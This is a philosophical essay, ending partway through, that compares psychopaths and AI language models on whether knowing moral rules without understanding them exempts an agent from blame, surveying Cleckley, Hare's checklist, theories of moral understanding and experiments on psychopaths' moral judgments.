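# Psychopaths, AI systems and moral rules known without understanding

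## The comparison between psychopaths and AI systems

Psychopathy is a personality condition marked by shallow emotions, a lack of remorse and empathy, manipulativeness and, in its clinical form, antisocial behavior. It does not impair intelligence, and psychopaths can usually say which acts are wrong, but the wrongness does not seem to matter to them. Psychologists often say that psychopaths "know the words but not the music". Many philosophers conclude that psychopaths are not fully to blame for what they do.

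Journalists have compared AI systems to psychopaths since at least 2018, and philosophers and legal scholars later did the same. The comparison is especially tempting for language models, the systems behind chat assistants, which learn from text to produce text. A language model will usually give a sensible answer when asked whether an act is wrong, but it may not understand why the answer is right. If it doesn't, perhaps it, like a psychopath, is not an appropriate target for blame.

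### The phrase and its history

Mitchell and Blair (2000), in *State of the art*, credit the phrase to J. H. Johns and H. C. Quay, who used it in a 1962 paper on psychopathic and neurotic military offenders. The "words" in the phrase were words for emotions. Mitchell and Blair write that people who begin to work with psychopaths soon notice a mismatch between how psychopaths talk about emotion and how they appear to experience it.

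Philosophers later gave the phrase a moral form. Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, applies it to Dan, a successful media figure whom the psychologist Elton McNeil knew and wrote about. As a teenager, Dan felt nothing at his best friend's funeral and realized that night that he would not miss his parents either. He could still pass for a caring and trustworthy friend. In the line Denham quotes, Dan "knew the words of morality but did not hear its music". The step from emotion to morality is substantial, because someone might never feel guilt and still understand perfectly well why cruelty is wrong. Applying the moral version to psychopaths assumes that they lack this understanding.

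Hervey Cleckley, a psychiatrist at a state hospital in Georgia, found that about an eighth of his patients fit no existing diagnosis, according to The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the “Psychopath”*. They conversed pleasantly and passed mental examinations, but their records showed wrecked lives. In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), Cleckley classified them as a distinct type, the psychopath. He wrote that goodness and evil have "no actual meaning" for the psychopath. In *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, the legal scholar Elina Nerantzi (2025) quotes another passage from the book, which says that the psychopath "can repeat the words and say glibly that he understands" but has no way of realizing that he does not.

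In *Psychopathic Personality*, a later encyclopedia article, Cleckley compared psychopathy with speech disorders. Damage to the tongue garbles a person's speech but leaves the inner use of language intact. In semantic aphasia, which Henry Head had described in the 1920s, the patient pronounces words clearly, often in complete and grammatical sentences, but the sentences mean little or nothing. Cleckley thought the psychopath's trouble was of this second, central kind. In *Wonder Boy*, a book about the swindler Barry Minkow, Daniel Akst (1990) quotes Cleckley calling the psychopath "a subtly constructed reflex machine" that mimics the human personality perfectly.

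One patient in the encyclopedia article illustrates the kind of evidence Cleckley used. She was an intelligent, likeable woman in her early twenties who stole from her family and from shops, and ran up bills that put her father in serious financial difficulty. When someone exposed her lies, she usually admitted she was wrong and promised to reform. After several stays in hospital, she wrote her psychiatrist a grateful letter saying that she now understood herself and hoped to make those who had saved her proud. Several relapses later, she was still naming him to employers as a reference for her "high moral standards", apparently sure that he would vouch for them. Nothing she said in an interview would have revealed that she lacked understanding, so Cleckley inferred it from years of conduct that contradicted her words. He conceded that this hidden defect was a hypothesis that no objective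 evidence could yet establish.

### What psychopathy is and how psychologists measure it

Real psychopaths differ from the film stereotype of a sadist who does evil for its own sake. Wonderly notes in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* that they are not especially sadistic, do not usually suffer from delusions or compulsions, and typically score at or above the average on intelligence tests. They are also impulsive, often against their own interest. The psychologist Robert Hare describes a man who was on his way to a party when he realized he had left his wallet at home. Instead of going back for it, he armed himself with a piece of wood and held up a nearby gas station, badly injuring the attendant.

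Hare turned Cleckley's description into a rating scale, and most studies now use his 1991 Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R). An assessor interviews the person, reads the case files and rates 20 items, including superficial charm, pathological lying, lack of remorse, shallow affect, impulsivity and juvenile delinquency. Each item is worth 0, 1 or 2 points, for a maximum of 40. The usual threshold for psychopathy is 30, and according to Wonderly, the average person scores about 4.

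Ene, Wong and Salali (2022) explain in *Is it good to be bad?* that the items fall into two main groups. Factor 1 covers emotional and interpersonal traits, such as callousness and manipulativeness. Factor 2 covers disinhibition and chronic antisocial behavior. Philosophers who write about moral understanding care mostly about Factor 1, especially three of its items: lack of remorse, shallow affect and callousness. Together these are worth six points, so a person could in principle score zero on all three and still reach 34. This would be very unusual, since the traits tend to go together, but it means a score above 30 is strong evidence rather than proof of the emotional deficits that the philosophical argument depends on.

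Hare developed the checklist with prisoners, and it gives crime more weight than Cleckley did. Cleckley defined psychopathy by personality traits and held that not all psychopaths are criminals. Prevalence estimates depend a good deal on the instrument used. In *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) pooled 16 samples with 11,497 adults and put the prevalence at 4.5% across all instruments, but only 1.2% by Hare's revised checklist, the PCL-R.

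Researchers use "subclinical psychopathy" in more than one sense. Sanz-García and colleagues report that in some studies it means a PCL-R score of at least 25. Nerantzi uses it for people whose Factor 1 scores are as high as in clinical cases but whose Factor 2 scores are only mildly raised. Such people are callous and manipulative, but they plan well, hold down jobs and stay out of prison. Nerantzi compares AI with psychopaths of this kind, whereas much of the research on psychopathy has been done on offenders.

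In either sense, psychopathy has no sharp boundary, because psychopathic traits lie on a continuum with normal personality. *A Bayesian Account of Psychopathy* calls "a psychopath" technically a misnomer, because it suggests someone different in kind from other people. Psychopathy is also not an official diagnosis in the American Psychiatric Association's manual. The nearest entry, antisocial personality disorder, has much broader criteria and, as The New Republic points out, leaves out lack of empathy and shallow affect. "Psychopath" is best read as shorthand for a person high on the scale. If moral understanding also comes in degrees, judgments about psychopaths' responsibility may have to as well.

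### Moral agents, excuses and exemptions

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. For example, a shopper acts as a moral agent when she notices that the cashier has given her too much change and returns the extra because it is not hers. If she had knowingly kept it, the cashier could fairly have resented her for it.

Moral agents sometimes do harm without deserving blame for it. If a man on a crowded bus treads on a stranger's foot because the driver brakes hard, he has an excuse, which is a reason not to blame a responsible agent for a particular act. He is still as answerable as anyone for his other actions. The philosopher P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, which shaped much of the later debate, mentions ignorance, mistake and accident as factors that can make condemnation inappropriate.

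A toddler who bites her brother may have meant to do it, and no accident or mistake explains it. Her parents still don't hold it against her, because she is not yet able to answer for such things. She has an exemption, which is a ground for not treating a being as a responsible agent, either at all or in some domain. Paul Russell, writing on Strawson, says that people put aside resentment and similar reactions toward an exempt being and take an "objective attitude", treating it as something to manage rather than someone to reason with. They may still restrain it, with good reason.

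If psychopaths permanently lack moral understanding, the reason not to blame them would be an exemption rather than an excuse, although writers on the subject often call both "excuses". The exemption might be partial, covering moral wrongs but leaving psychopaths answerable for other failures, such as ruining their own prospects.

Wonderly observes that people do not blame lions, toddlers or those experiencing psychotic delusions, because none of these can fully grasp what they are doing or rationally control it. It is harder to say whether psychopaths should also be exempt from blame. They know that theft and assault bring punishment, and sometimes hold back for that reason. They also know that other people approve of generosity and disapprove of deceit, and will present themselves as generous or honest to get what they want.

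### How the comparison reached AI

The comparison first appeared in the press. Nerantzi cites headlines from a 2018 story about Norman, "the world's first psychopath AI", and a 2019 story on what psychopaths could teach us about AI. The most sweeping headline was *All AI’s Are Psychopaths*, for a 2020 Mind Matters article by the software architect Brendan Dixon.

Dixon contrasts children, who keep asking "why?", with AI systems, which he says do not ask the question and cannot answer it. As evidence, he cites an MIT experiment in which researchers trained a deep-learning system on a simple virtual world of moving objects. The system answered about 90% of questions such as what color an object was, but about 10% of questions about cause and effect. Dixon argues that because we sometimes call a person who cannot understand the implications of moral choices a psychopath, all AIs are psychopaths.

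Poor causal reasoning was never a close parallel between psychopaths and AI systems, because psychopaths have no general difficulty with cause and effect. The evidence about AI systems is also dated, since language models now answer "why" questions, including moral ones, at length and often well. But the article's subtitle also says that AI systems "don't care why", and a test of causal reasoning doesn't measure whether they care.

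The philosophical work takes up this second complaint. Nerantzi opens with Jack Henry Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath with a long criminal record, who wrote in 1981 that there were emotions he knew "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". A language model depends at least as much on text for what it knows about emotions. Nerantzi examines what psychopaths and AI systems may share, chiefly a lack of moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, and what follows for blame and punishment. She does not take the analogy literally, because AI systems are not human and nobody has shown that they are sentient (able to have experiences that feel good or bad). People have argued for decades about the responsibility of psychopaths, and she expects a comparison with the debate about AI to reveal unstated assumptions in both.

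### The argument

Two terms need fixing first. A moral verdict is a statement that an act is right or wrong, whatever lies behind it. Moral understanding is a grasp of why the act is right or wrong, one that lets a person explain the reason and apply it to new cases. With these in hand, the reasoning that leads from psychopaths to AI systems has four steps:

1. Psychopaths give correct moral verdicts without moral understanding.
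2. Whoever lacks moral understanding is not morally responsible.
3. AI systems give correct moral verdicts without moral understanding.
4. So AI systems are not morally responsible.

Steps 2 and 3 entail the conclusion without step 1, provided that "moral understanding" means the same thing in both. The argument mentions psychopaths for reasons other than validity.

Step 2, the claim that people who lack moral understanding don't deserve full blame, is very general. The natural way to test it is to find people who lack moral understanding and little else. Toddlers are a poor test because they also lack self-control, foresight and most knowledge of the world, and any of these might be the real reason nobody blames them. Someone in the grip of a delusion is a poor test too, because he is wrong about the facts. Psychopaths come much closer to isolating the one factor, if step 1 is true of them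 and they do lack moral understanding. Anyone who is convinced on reflection that psychopaths deserve full blame for their cruelties has a reason to reject step 2, while anyone who finds such blame misplaced has some support for it.

Psychopaths serve as a model for step 3. If step 1 is true, a speaker can fluently give the right verdicts, and persuade experienced psychiatrists, without understanding what makes those verdicts right. A language model's fluency would then not be enough to show that it understands. It would not follow that the model lacks understanding, because AI systems reach their verdicts very differently from human beings, so step 3 needs its own evidence.

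The conclusion could therefore still hold even if step 1 is false. If psychopaths fully understand morality but do not care about it, they cannot serve as a test of step 2, and philosophers would have to find another, but AI systems might still lack moral understanding. The conclusion applies only to AI systems. The people who build, sell and use them are ordinary moral agents, and the four steps do not excuse or exempt them.

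## Knowing a moral rule and understanding it

People who discuss psychopaths often grant that they "know right from wrong" and then add that they don't really understand it. Both statements can be true, because knowing right from wrong can mean at least five different things. An example adapted from Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) helps to separate them. Aleks is choosing a way home. One path is quick, but taking it would injure a bystander. The other takes longer and hurts nobody. Suppose that Aleks is on a bicycle, and that the shortcut runs through a passage so narrow that he would knock down a woman standing in it. There are five things that might be true of him:

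1. He can state the rule. If someone asks, he says that taking the shortcut would be wrong.
2. He knows on another's word that it would be wrong, because a friend he has good reason to trust told him so.
3. He understands why it would be wrong.
4. He appreciates its wrongness, meaning that he counts the woman's injury against the shortcut when he decides what to do.
5. Its wrongness moves him, and he takes the long way.

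The five are not levels that build on one another. Some people would take the long way without being able to say why, and others could explain exactly why the shortcut is wrong but give that explanation no weight.

### Reciting a rule and taking someone's word for it

Aleks can easily state the rule without believing it. He might have memorized it for a road-safety test, or he might say it because his listener wants to hear it. If the question changed slightly, he might have nothing to say.

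If he believes his friend, he has a true belief from a reliable source, and he can act on it by staying out of the passage. But he may not know what to do when circumstances change. Alison Hills illustrated this in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) with a case that Sliwa discusses in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017). Mary, who has thought hard about vegetarianism, tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern animal farming is cruel. Assuming that Mary is right, Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong and why, but she can't say whether it is also wrong to eat fish, or animals that farmers treat well. Aleks is in a similar position if his friend adds "because you'd hurt someone". He may not be able to tell whether the shortcut would still be wrong if the woman stepped aside, or if he were rushing a choking child to a doctor.

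Most people will take a stranger's word for a train time but feel that something is wrong when an adult takes his moral views from others. Robert Hopkins, quoted in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, thinks that such a person can have moral knowledge, but that some further norm may forbid settling for it. Jones and Schroeter (2014) hold that someone who learns of a moral reason from another person can act for that reason. Hills denies this, because the person does not yet understand the reason. Jones and Schroeter seem right, at least about the simple case. If Aleks goes the long way because his friend said he would otherwise hurt someone, the woman's safety looks like his reason, even if he would handle a harder case badly.

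### Hills's six abilities

For Hills, understanding why something is wrong consists in being able to do certain things with the explanation. Let *p* be the claim that the shortcut is wrong, and let *q* be the reason, which is that it would injure the woman to save a few minutes. Hills also requires a similar but not identical case, with its own claim *p′* and reason *q′*. Take a builder who could finish early by throwing rubble into a yard where people are sitting. Someone who understands why *p* can do six things:

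| Ability | Aleks |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why *p* | His friend says "you'd hurt her just to get home sooner", and he sees how that makes the shortcut wrong. |
| Explain why *p* in his own words | He can put the point to another cyclist without repeating his friend's sentence. |
| Conclude from *q* that *p*, or that probably *p* | Nobody has told him that the shortcut is wrong. He learns that it would injure the woman and works out the rest. |
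| Conclude from *q′* that *p′*, or that probably *p′* | He hears what the rubble would do to the people in the yard and concludes that throwing it would be wrong. |
| Given *p*, supply the right explanation, *q* | Told only that the shortcut is wrong, he points to the woman and not to the "no cycling" sign. |
| Given *p′*, supply the right explanation, *q′* | Told only that the builder would be acting wrongly, he points to the people in the yard and not to the noise. |

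Hills thinks each of these abilities is necessary. She suspects that together they are sufficient, provided *p* is true and *q* is the reason for it, though she allows that there may be further requirements.

Someone who had memorized the friend's explanation could seem to have several of these abilities if asked only about the shortcut. An answer about the builder is harder to fake, because Aleks has to work out which features of his own case carry over. The injury matters, but the bicycle and the narrow passage don't. Hills's account therefore suggests testing understanding by varying the case and asking again. But none of the six abilities involves feeling anything for the woman or caring what happens to her.

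### Understanding without explanations

Sliwa thinks Hills has described people who are good at moral reasoning and left out many who understand morality well. Sliwa's character Julie is honest and kind, and she reliably does the right thing because she responds to the features that make it right. If someone asks her to justify herself, she may just shrug and say it's the right thing to do. She can still guide others by example, or by asking questions that help a friend notice something he missed. If Aleks were like Julie, he would see the woman, brake and turn around, but he might have nothing useful to say about builders. He would lack understanding on Hills's account, but Sliwa would say he has a good deal of it.

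Sliwa also cites George Orwell's account of an execution in Burma. On the way to the gallows, the prisoner stepped aside to avoid a puddle. Orwell wrote that until that moment he had never realized what it means to destroy a healthy, conscious man. He was struck by the wrongness of the killing as he watched, without reasoning his way to a new conclusion.

Sliwa proposes that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, or more exactly, to acquire moral knowledge when the relevant evidence is available. It is comparable to color vision, which lets people learn the colors of things by looking, but it does not depend on any one sense. Perception, imagination, intuition, emotion and reasoning can all contribute, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Sliwa says that a person with impaired emotional responses may compensate by developing the capacity for moral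 reasoning. On this view, a psychopath's shallow emotions would not by themselves show that he lacks moral understanding.

Sliwa argues that Eleanor lacks understanding simply because she knows less than Mary. Mary knows about the crowded stalls, the separation of animals from their young and the fear on the way to slaughter, and enough long conversations could in principle teach Eleanor the same. The philosopher Stephen Grimm had already objected to this kind of view, pointing out that a student can accept every line of a proof on a teacher's authority and still not see why the theorem is true. Sliwa replies that accepting a sentence is not the same as learning what the speaker knows. When a doctor and a layman hear that a friend died of "small cell carcinoma", both believe it, but the doctor learns more. This explains why testimony so often fails to produce understanding. It is less clear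 that it answers Grimm's objection, because his student seems to need to see how the lines fit together more than he needs further information.

Belkoniene (2024), in *Moral understanding*, takes a position between the two. Like Sliwa, he treats the grasp involved in moral understanding as a kind of knowledge, but he says that it must rest on the person's moral appreciation, which he links to the virtues.

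The disagreement affects what counts as evidence of moral understanding. The abilities Hills describes show up in conversation, so an articulate person has a large advantage. On Sliwa's account, what someone notices without prompting also matters. Conduct is still uncertain evidence, because people sometimes know what is right and do something else.

### Explaining a wrong and counting it against the act

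A hedge fund manager is considering buying the rights to a drug that many people desperately need and raising its price for a massive profit. He agrees that this would be wrong and gives a good explanation: he could not justify it to the patients, who could reasonably reject any principle that let him profit by doing such harm to their health. Then he thinks, "So what?" He believes he should do whatever makes the most money, so he buys the rights and raises the price.

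Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, uses this character to argue that moral understanding requires more than knowing why acts are wrong. The manager also needs to understand how an act's wrongness bears on what he should do, and he doesn't. Aleks would have the same failing if he could explain well why the shortcut is wrong but did not count any of that as a reason to go the other way.

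Dishaw answers the obvious objection that the manager understands everything and just has bad motives by comparing him with a weak-willed manager, who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price but does it anyway because the money is too tempting. The weak-willed manager has a problem with motivation. The original manager never reached the conclusion that he shouldn't raise the price, so something is also wrong with his thinking.

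Another reply is that the original manager can't understand why the act is wrong, because he doesn't understand what wrongness is. Dishaw thinks this demands too much. Suppose Zoe became an ophthalmologist for the pay and the chance to help people. Alice can understand why Zoe did this without knowing that ophthalmologists are doctors, because that fact plays no part in the explanation. Similarly, the manager explains why the act is wrong by what he would be doing to the patients, and his explanation doesn't depend on the further fact that wrongness is a reason to refrain.

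Dishaw argues convincingly that the two managers fail in different ways. It is more debatable whether the original manager lacks understanding or instead has a false belief about what he has reason to do, partly because philosophers disagree about what recognizing a reason involves. Some think it is purely a matter of belief, while others think it includes some disposition to give the reason weight in deciding. On the second view, a person cannot appreciate a wrong without being at least somewhat moved by it.

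Semler describes someone with nearly the opposite problem. He knows that causing pain counts against an act, but he has trouble reading faces and often fails to notice that anyone is in pain. More information would help him, but it is hard to see what information would help the hedge fund manager or a psychopath. The philosopher Carl Elliott finds it difficult to maintain that a psychopath is ignorant of morality in the way that someone might be ignorant of a fact, though he thinks the psychopath's understanding might be impaired in other ways. Baxter (2017) likewise observes that psychopaths don't appear to be mistaken about the facts bearing on their choices, but do appear to lack some important understanding of the world. If Aleks doesn't realize that there is a woman in the passage, a shout is enough to correct him, but telling psychopaths the rule again doesn't give them whatever they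 lack. Cleckley's patient readily admitted that her thefts and lies were wrong, and she went back to them.

### Moral and conventional rules

Aleks might see nothing wrong with the shortcut except that somebody has prohibited it. Psychologists have a standard way to test for this attitude. Elliot Turiel began comparing children's views of acts such as hitting with their views of acts such as wearing pajamas to school in the 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. A moral wrong is usually serious, and it is wrong in other places and at other times, even if an authority permits it. People usually explain why it is wrong by pointing to harm, injustice or a violation of rights. A conventional wrong is typically less serious and is wrong only locally. A teacher or a government can abolish the rule, and people justify it by appeal to custom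 or good order.

Suppose the town requires cyclists to ring a bell at the entrance to the passage. If the council repealed that rule, Aleks could ride in silence and do nothing wrong, but the council could not make it acceptable to knock the woman down. Most children can draw this kind of distinction by age four.

It is much less certain that the distinction separates moral rules from other rules. The marks of a moral rule don't always occur together. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out that pinching someone hurts, yet it is plausibly less serious than parking across a freeway entry ramp at rush hour. Boxers can give each other permission to punch, though the rule against punching people is clearly a moral one. And some moral theories, such as the view that right and wrong depend on God's commands, make authority essential to morality.

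Turiel took two of the marks, independence of authority and generality, from philosophers' attempts to define morality, which had ended without agreement. A possible defense of using them is that moral judgment is a natural kind, like water or gold. If the marks regularly occur together in clear cases, psychologists may have discovered what moral judgments are, whatever the philosophers' definitions said. The marks do tend to occur together for schoolyard offenses, but the pattern often broke down when Kelly and colleagues (2007) and Fessler and colleagues (2015) asked about adult wrongs such as whipping and slavery. Other researchers have challenged both studies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question as open.

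A separate dispute is about whether people judge an act morally wrong only if they think it harms someone. Richard Shweder and colleagues asked orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar about a son who has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. They treated this as a moral wrong, although an outsider would see no victim. Turiel and colleagues replied that the participants did see a victim, because they believed the father's soul would not receive salvation. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues then tried stories about acts meant to be harmless, including one about a family that eats its dog after a car has killed it. Many people still gave answers that the researchers counted as moral, but the researchers did not ask whether an authority could permit the act. Berniūnas and colleagues did ask this in later studies, and participants still treated some acts that they themselves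 called harmless as moral violations.

Other results favor Turiel. Shaun Nichols found that people thought it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his water glass before drinking from it, even if the host allowed it. Nichols attributed this to disgust. When Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment, 71% of their participants said the spitting negatively affected the other guests. As for authority, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Moral Development* reports that most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong, but that cultures differ on whether force ordered by an authority is wrong.

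The distinction is still useful for judging whether Aleks appreciates the wrong. If he thinks the council could make it acceptable to injure the woman, he does not see her injury as a reason in its own right. If he says it could not, he is right, but possibly for the wrong reason.

### "Wrong" in inverted commas

Levy illustrates the problem using the example of an anthropologist who has spent years in a community. She can say which acts its members consider wrong, and she could learn which of these an elder may permit and how people would justify each prohibition, all without believing that any of the acts is wrong. When she calls one of them "wrong", she uses the word in inverted commas to mean "what people here call wrong". If Aleks talks this way about his own town, he can say that the shortcut is "wrong" and that it would stay "wrong" whatever the council decided, and both statements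 would correctly report what his neighbors think.

The phrase "inverted commas" comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare, not Robert Hare, the psychologist behind the psychopathy checklist. In metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are, philosophers use it in the debate about the amoralist, a person who seems to make moral judgments but has no inclination to act on them. Internalists hold that a genuine moral judgment brings some motivation with it. They conclude that a true amoralist is impossible, and that anyone who looks like one must be insincere or speaking in inverted commas. Externalists hold that motivation requires a separate desire, which a person might lack. Psychopaths seem to support the externalists, and the philosopher Adina Roskies's phrase for them is "walking counterexamples" to internalism.

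An inverted-commas speaker and an amoralist could say the same things and both ride through the passage. But the inverted-commas speaker believes that other people disapprove of the shortcut, while the amoralist believes that it is wrong and does not care.

Levy thinks psychopaths are closer to the inverted-commas speaker, at least where the wrongness of an act depends on the distress it causes. Knowledge requires belief, so a person who merely tracks how others use "wrong" lacks the moral knowledge his words suggest. Unlike the internalists, Levy does not base his view of psychopaths on their lack of motivation. He predicts that psychopaths with no incentive to make a good impression would, if asked the right questions, deny that certain rules bind them. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, similarly says that psychopaths' moral talk is in effect in inverted commas, and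 that they can state moral rules without appreciating them. Victor Kumar takes the more moderate view that psychopaths partly grasp moral concepts and make what he calls "proto moral judgments".

### What the "music" could be

An inverted-commas speaker has the "words" of morality if those are the rules and the ability to state them. Believing the rules on a trusted friend's authority adds sincerity, but that seems too little to count as the "music". Hills's six abilities don't seem to be the music either, since the hedge fund manager could have all of them. Orwell's experience is a better candidate for the music. He must already have known that hanging kills healthy people, but watching the prisoner avoid the puddle changed how that fact struck him.

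Being moved to act on a moral rule is too strong a requirement for understanding it. The weak-willed manager recognizes that he shouldn't raise the price but gives in to temptation, as most people sometimes do, and nobody would say that he knows the rule without understanding it.

Appreciation fits "the music" best. When Cleckley wrote that good and evil have no actual meaning for the psychopath, he meant something close to a person who can explain why the shortcut is wrong but gives the woman's injury no weight against taking it. The music could also be a feeling, such as compassion for the woman, since the original phrase was about emotion. Whether anyone could appreciate the wrong without such a feeling is a further question.

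If moral understanding consists only of Hills's six abilities, a psychopath who has them all is a counterexample to step 1 of the argument about AI systems, and an AI system that has them all is a counterexample to step 3. If moral understanding also requires appreciation, even excellent explanations are not enough to show whether a psychopath or an AI system has it. The evidence must also include what they treat as a reason when they decide what to do.

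## What experiments show about psychopaths' moral judgment

Step 1 of the argument is that psychopaths give correct moral verdicts without moral understanding. Researchers can check the verdicts by asking for them. Understanding is harder to check, because lying and manipulation are among the defining traits of psychopathy, and a psychopath may say whatever he thinks the interviewer wants to hear.

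Clinicians have collected remarks that seem to show psychopaths' lack of moral understanding. Wonderly quotes a rapist with a high PCL-R score, who said of his victims: "They are frightened, right? But, you see, I don't really understand it." He explained that he had been scared himself and that it wasn't unpleasant. Another man described kidnapping and raping a woman and slitting her throat, then recommended "caring, communication and compassion" to his interviewer as the secret of a good relationship. But clinicians are more likely to remember and publish chilling remarks, and other violent offenders may say similar things. The advantage of experiments is that researchers ask psychopaths and comparable people who are not psychopaths the same questions.

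### Telling moral wrongs from conventional ones

Philosophers have relied heavily on an experiment that the psychologist James Blair published in 1995. Blair gave Turiel's moral/conventional task to twenty patients in secure psychiatric hospitals. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, the law classed them all as having "Psychopathic Disorder". Ten of the twenty counted as psychopaths on Hare's checklist. Blair described acts such as hitting another child or talking in class, and asked the patients whether each was wrong, how serious it was, why it was wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it.

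The comparison patients distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention, and the psychopaths largely failed to. Levy reports that the psychopaths tended to say that none of the acts would become acceptable, no matter who permitted them. They therefore treated breaches of convention, such as talking in class, like moral wrongs, such as hitting. Some later accounts wrongly say that they treated moral wrongs as mere conventions.

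Blair's theory of how children learn morality had led him to expect the reverse. *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* explains the theory in terms of conditioning. A child who hits another child sees the victim's distress, finds it unpleasant, and so comes to associate hitting with something bad. A child who does not find other people's distress unpleasant does not form this association. He might still learn that adults forbid hitting, but only in the way he learns that they forbid talking in class. The theory therefore predicts that such a person will say hitting is fine if the teacher allows it.

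Blair suggested that the psychopaths did not say this because they were trying to make a good impression. They were locked up and wanted to get out, so they condemned everything to show how thoroughly they had learned the rules. This is plausible, but the comparison patients presumably wanted to get out too, and they still drew the distinction. If the psychopaths were trying to sound like good citizens, they overdid it, which suggests that they didn't know what a good citizen would say about talking in class.

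Finlay (2011) argues along these lines in *The Selves and the Shoemaker* that psychopaths' moral judgments defer to other people's standards. Psychopaths often cite "the rules" as the reason an act is wrong, but they plainly give the rules no weight when deciding what to do. Finlay thinks they also have trouble understanding other people's emotions, so they sometimes get ordinary judgments wrong when they try to reproduce them, and often can't give the right grounds even when they get them right. Consistent with this, Blair's psychopaths mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the comparison patients did when explaining why an act was wrong. This may matter more for the question of understanding than their answers about the teacher's authority, because giving the right explanation for a verdict is one of the abilities on Hills's list.

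All of this evidence comes from twenty patients and from stories written for children. Later critics also noted that adult psychopaths in Blair's studies judged most acts forbidden, whereas juveniles with psychopathic tendencies judged most acts permissible. A lack of empathy doesn't obviously explain why the error would change direction with age.

### Removing the motive to look good

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl redesigned the task because psychopaths might have been faking their answers. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), they tested 109 incarcerated offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy, along with healthy people who were not in prison. They told participants beforehand that half of the listed acts were moral wrongs and half were conventional wrongs, and participants had to label each act as one or the other.

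Under these rules, offenders can no longer look good by calling every act morally wrong, because they would visibly misjudge half of them. The best way to look good is to sort the acts correctly, so offenders who want to look good and know the difference have good reason to show it.

Offenders with high total PCL-R scores sorted the acts about as accurately as those with low scores, and Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong. Researchers often divide the PCL-R into four facets, which cover interpersonal style, emotional deficits, lifestyle and antisocial behavior. Offenders with higher scores for emotional deficits or antisocial behavior did somewhat worse, and performance also varied with IQ. A defender of step 1 could cite the result for emotional deficits, but this is only one of the four facets, and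 the study doesn't suggest that people who score high on it are unable to tell the two kinds of wrong apart.

The new format also made the task easier, because someone who knows that exactly half of the acts are moral wrongs can pick out the most serious ones without thinking about authority. He could also pass by recalling which acts upset other people most. An anthropologist who uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean only what other people call wrong, would do very well on this test. Blair's version left participants free to exaggerate, while the forced-choice version gives them a hint, and neither tests whether a psychopath thinks a victim's pain is a reason not to hit someone.

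### Dilemmas and what people would do about them

A second group of experiments uses sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can flip a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another version, he can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Psychologists call harms like flipping the switch "impersonal" and harms like pushing the man "personal". Most people find personal harms harder to accept, even when the numbers are the same. If this reluctance comes from emotion, psychopaths should feel less of it and be more willing to push the man.

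Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser tested this prediction in the Netherlands and reported the results in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010). They gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. The psychopaths had unusually flat emotional responses. In a standard stress test, the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopaths. Still, all three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones, and to about the same extent. A man's group accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the answers.

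Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand the difference between right and wrong but don't care about it. Their experiment was small for such a strong conclusion. Comparing 14 psychopaths with 35 healthy men can reliably detect only large differences, of roughly 0.9 standard deviations or more. In 8 of the 11 personal dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, the psychopaths were on average more willing to cause it, and in four of these the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but a larger study might have found one that was. The researchers also set the threshold for psychopathy at a PCL-R score of 26 instead of the usual 30.

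To check that the psychopaths weren't just lying, the researchers also asked everyone how important it is to keep promises, not to steal, and so on. The psychopaths scored only slightly lower than the others. This is a weak check, though, because someone who lied about the trolley dilemmas would presumably lie in answer to these questions too.

Another problem is that participants answered "Would you X?", which concerns what they would do, not whether it would be right. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, separated these two questions in a study of 102 students. Students with stronger psychopathic traits, especially the emotional ones, were more likely to say that they would sacrifice one person to save others, but no more likely to say that doing so was acceptable. This fits the idea of knowing but not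 caring better than the Dutch results do. However, the students' traits were measured by a questionnaire they filled in about themselves, and probably few of them were psychopaths in the clinical sense.

Even if psychopaths know right from wrong in the way the Dutch researchers suggest, they may not understand it in the sense that matters for step 1. Cima and colleagues themselves say that normal emotional processing is probably most important for appreciating moral distinctions and for acting on them. The psychopaths they tested gave normal answers, but a person can do that while giving a victim's interests no weight. Dishaw's hedge fund manager never concluded that he shouldn't raise the price, so his problem is partly in his thinking, although the phrase "know but don't care" makes such problems sound purely motivational.

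### Pooling the results

Small studies have conflicting results, so it makes sense to combine them. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. It included studies of sacrificial dilemmas and of moral reasoning in the tradition of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, but not studies of the moral/conventional task.

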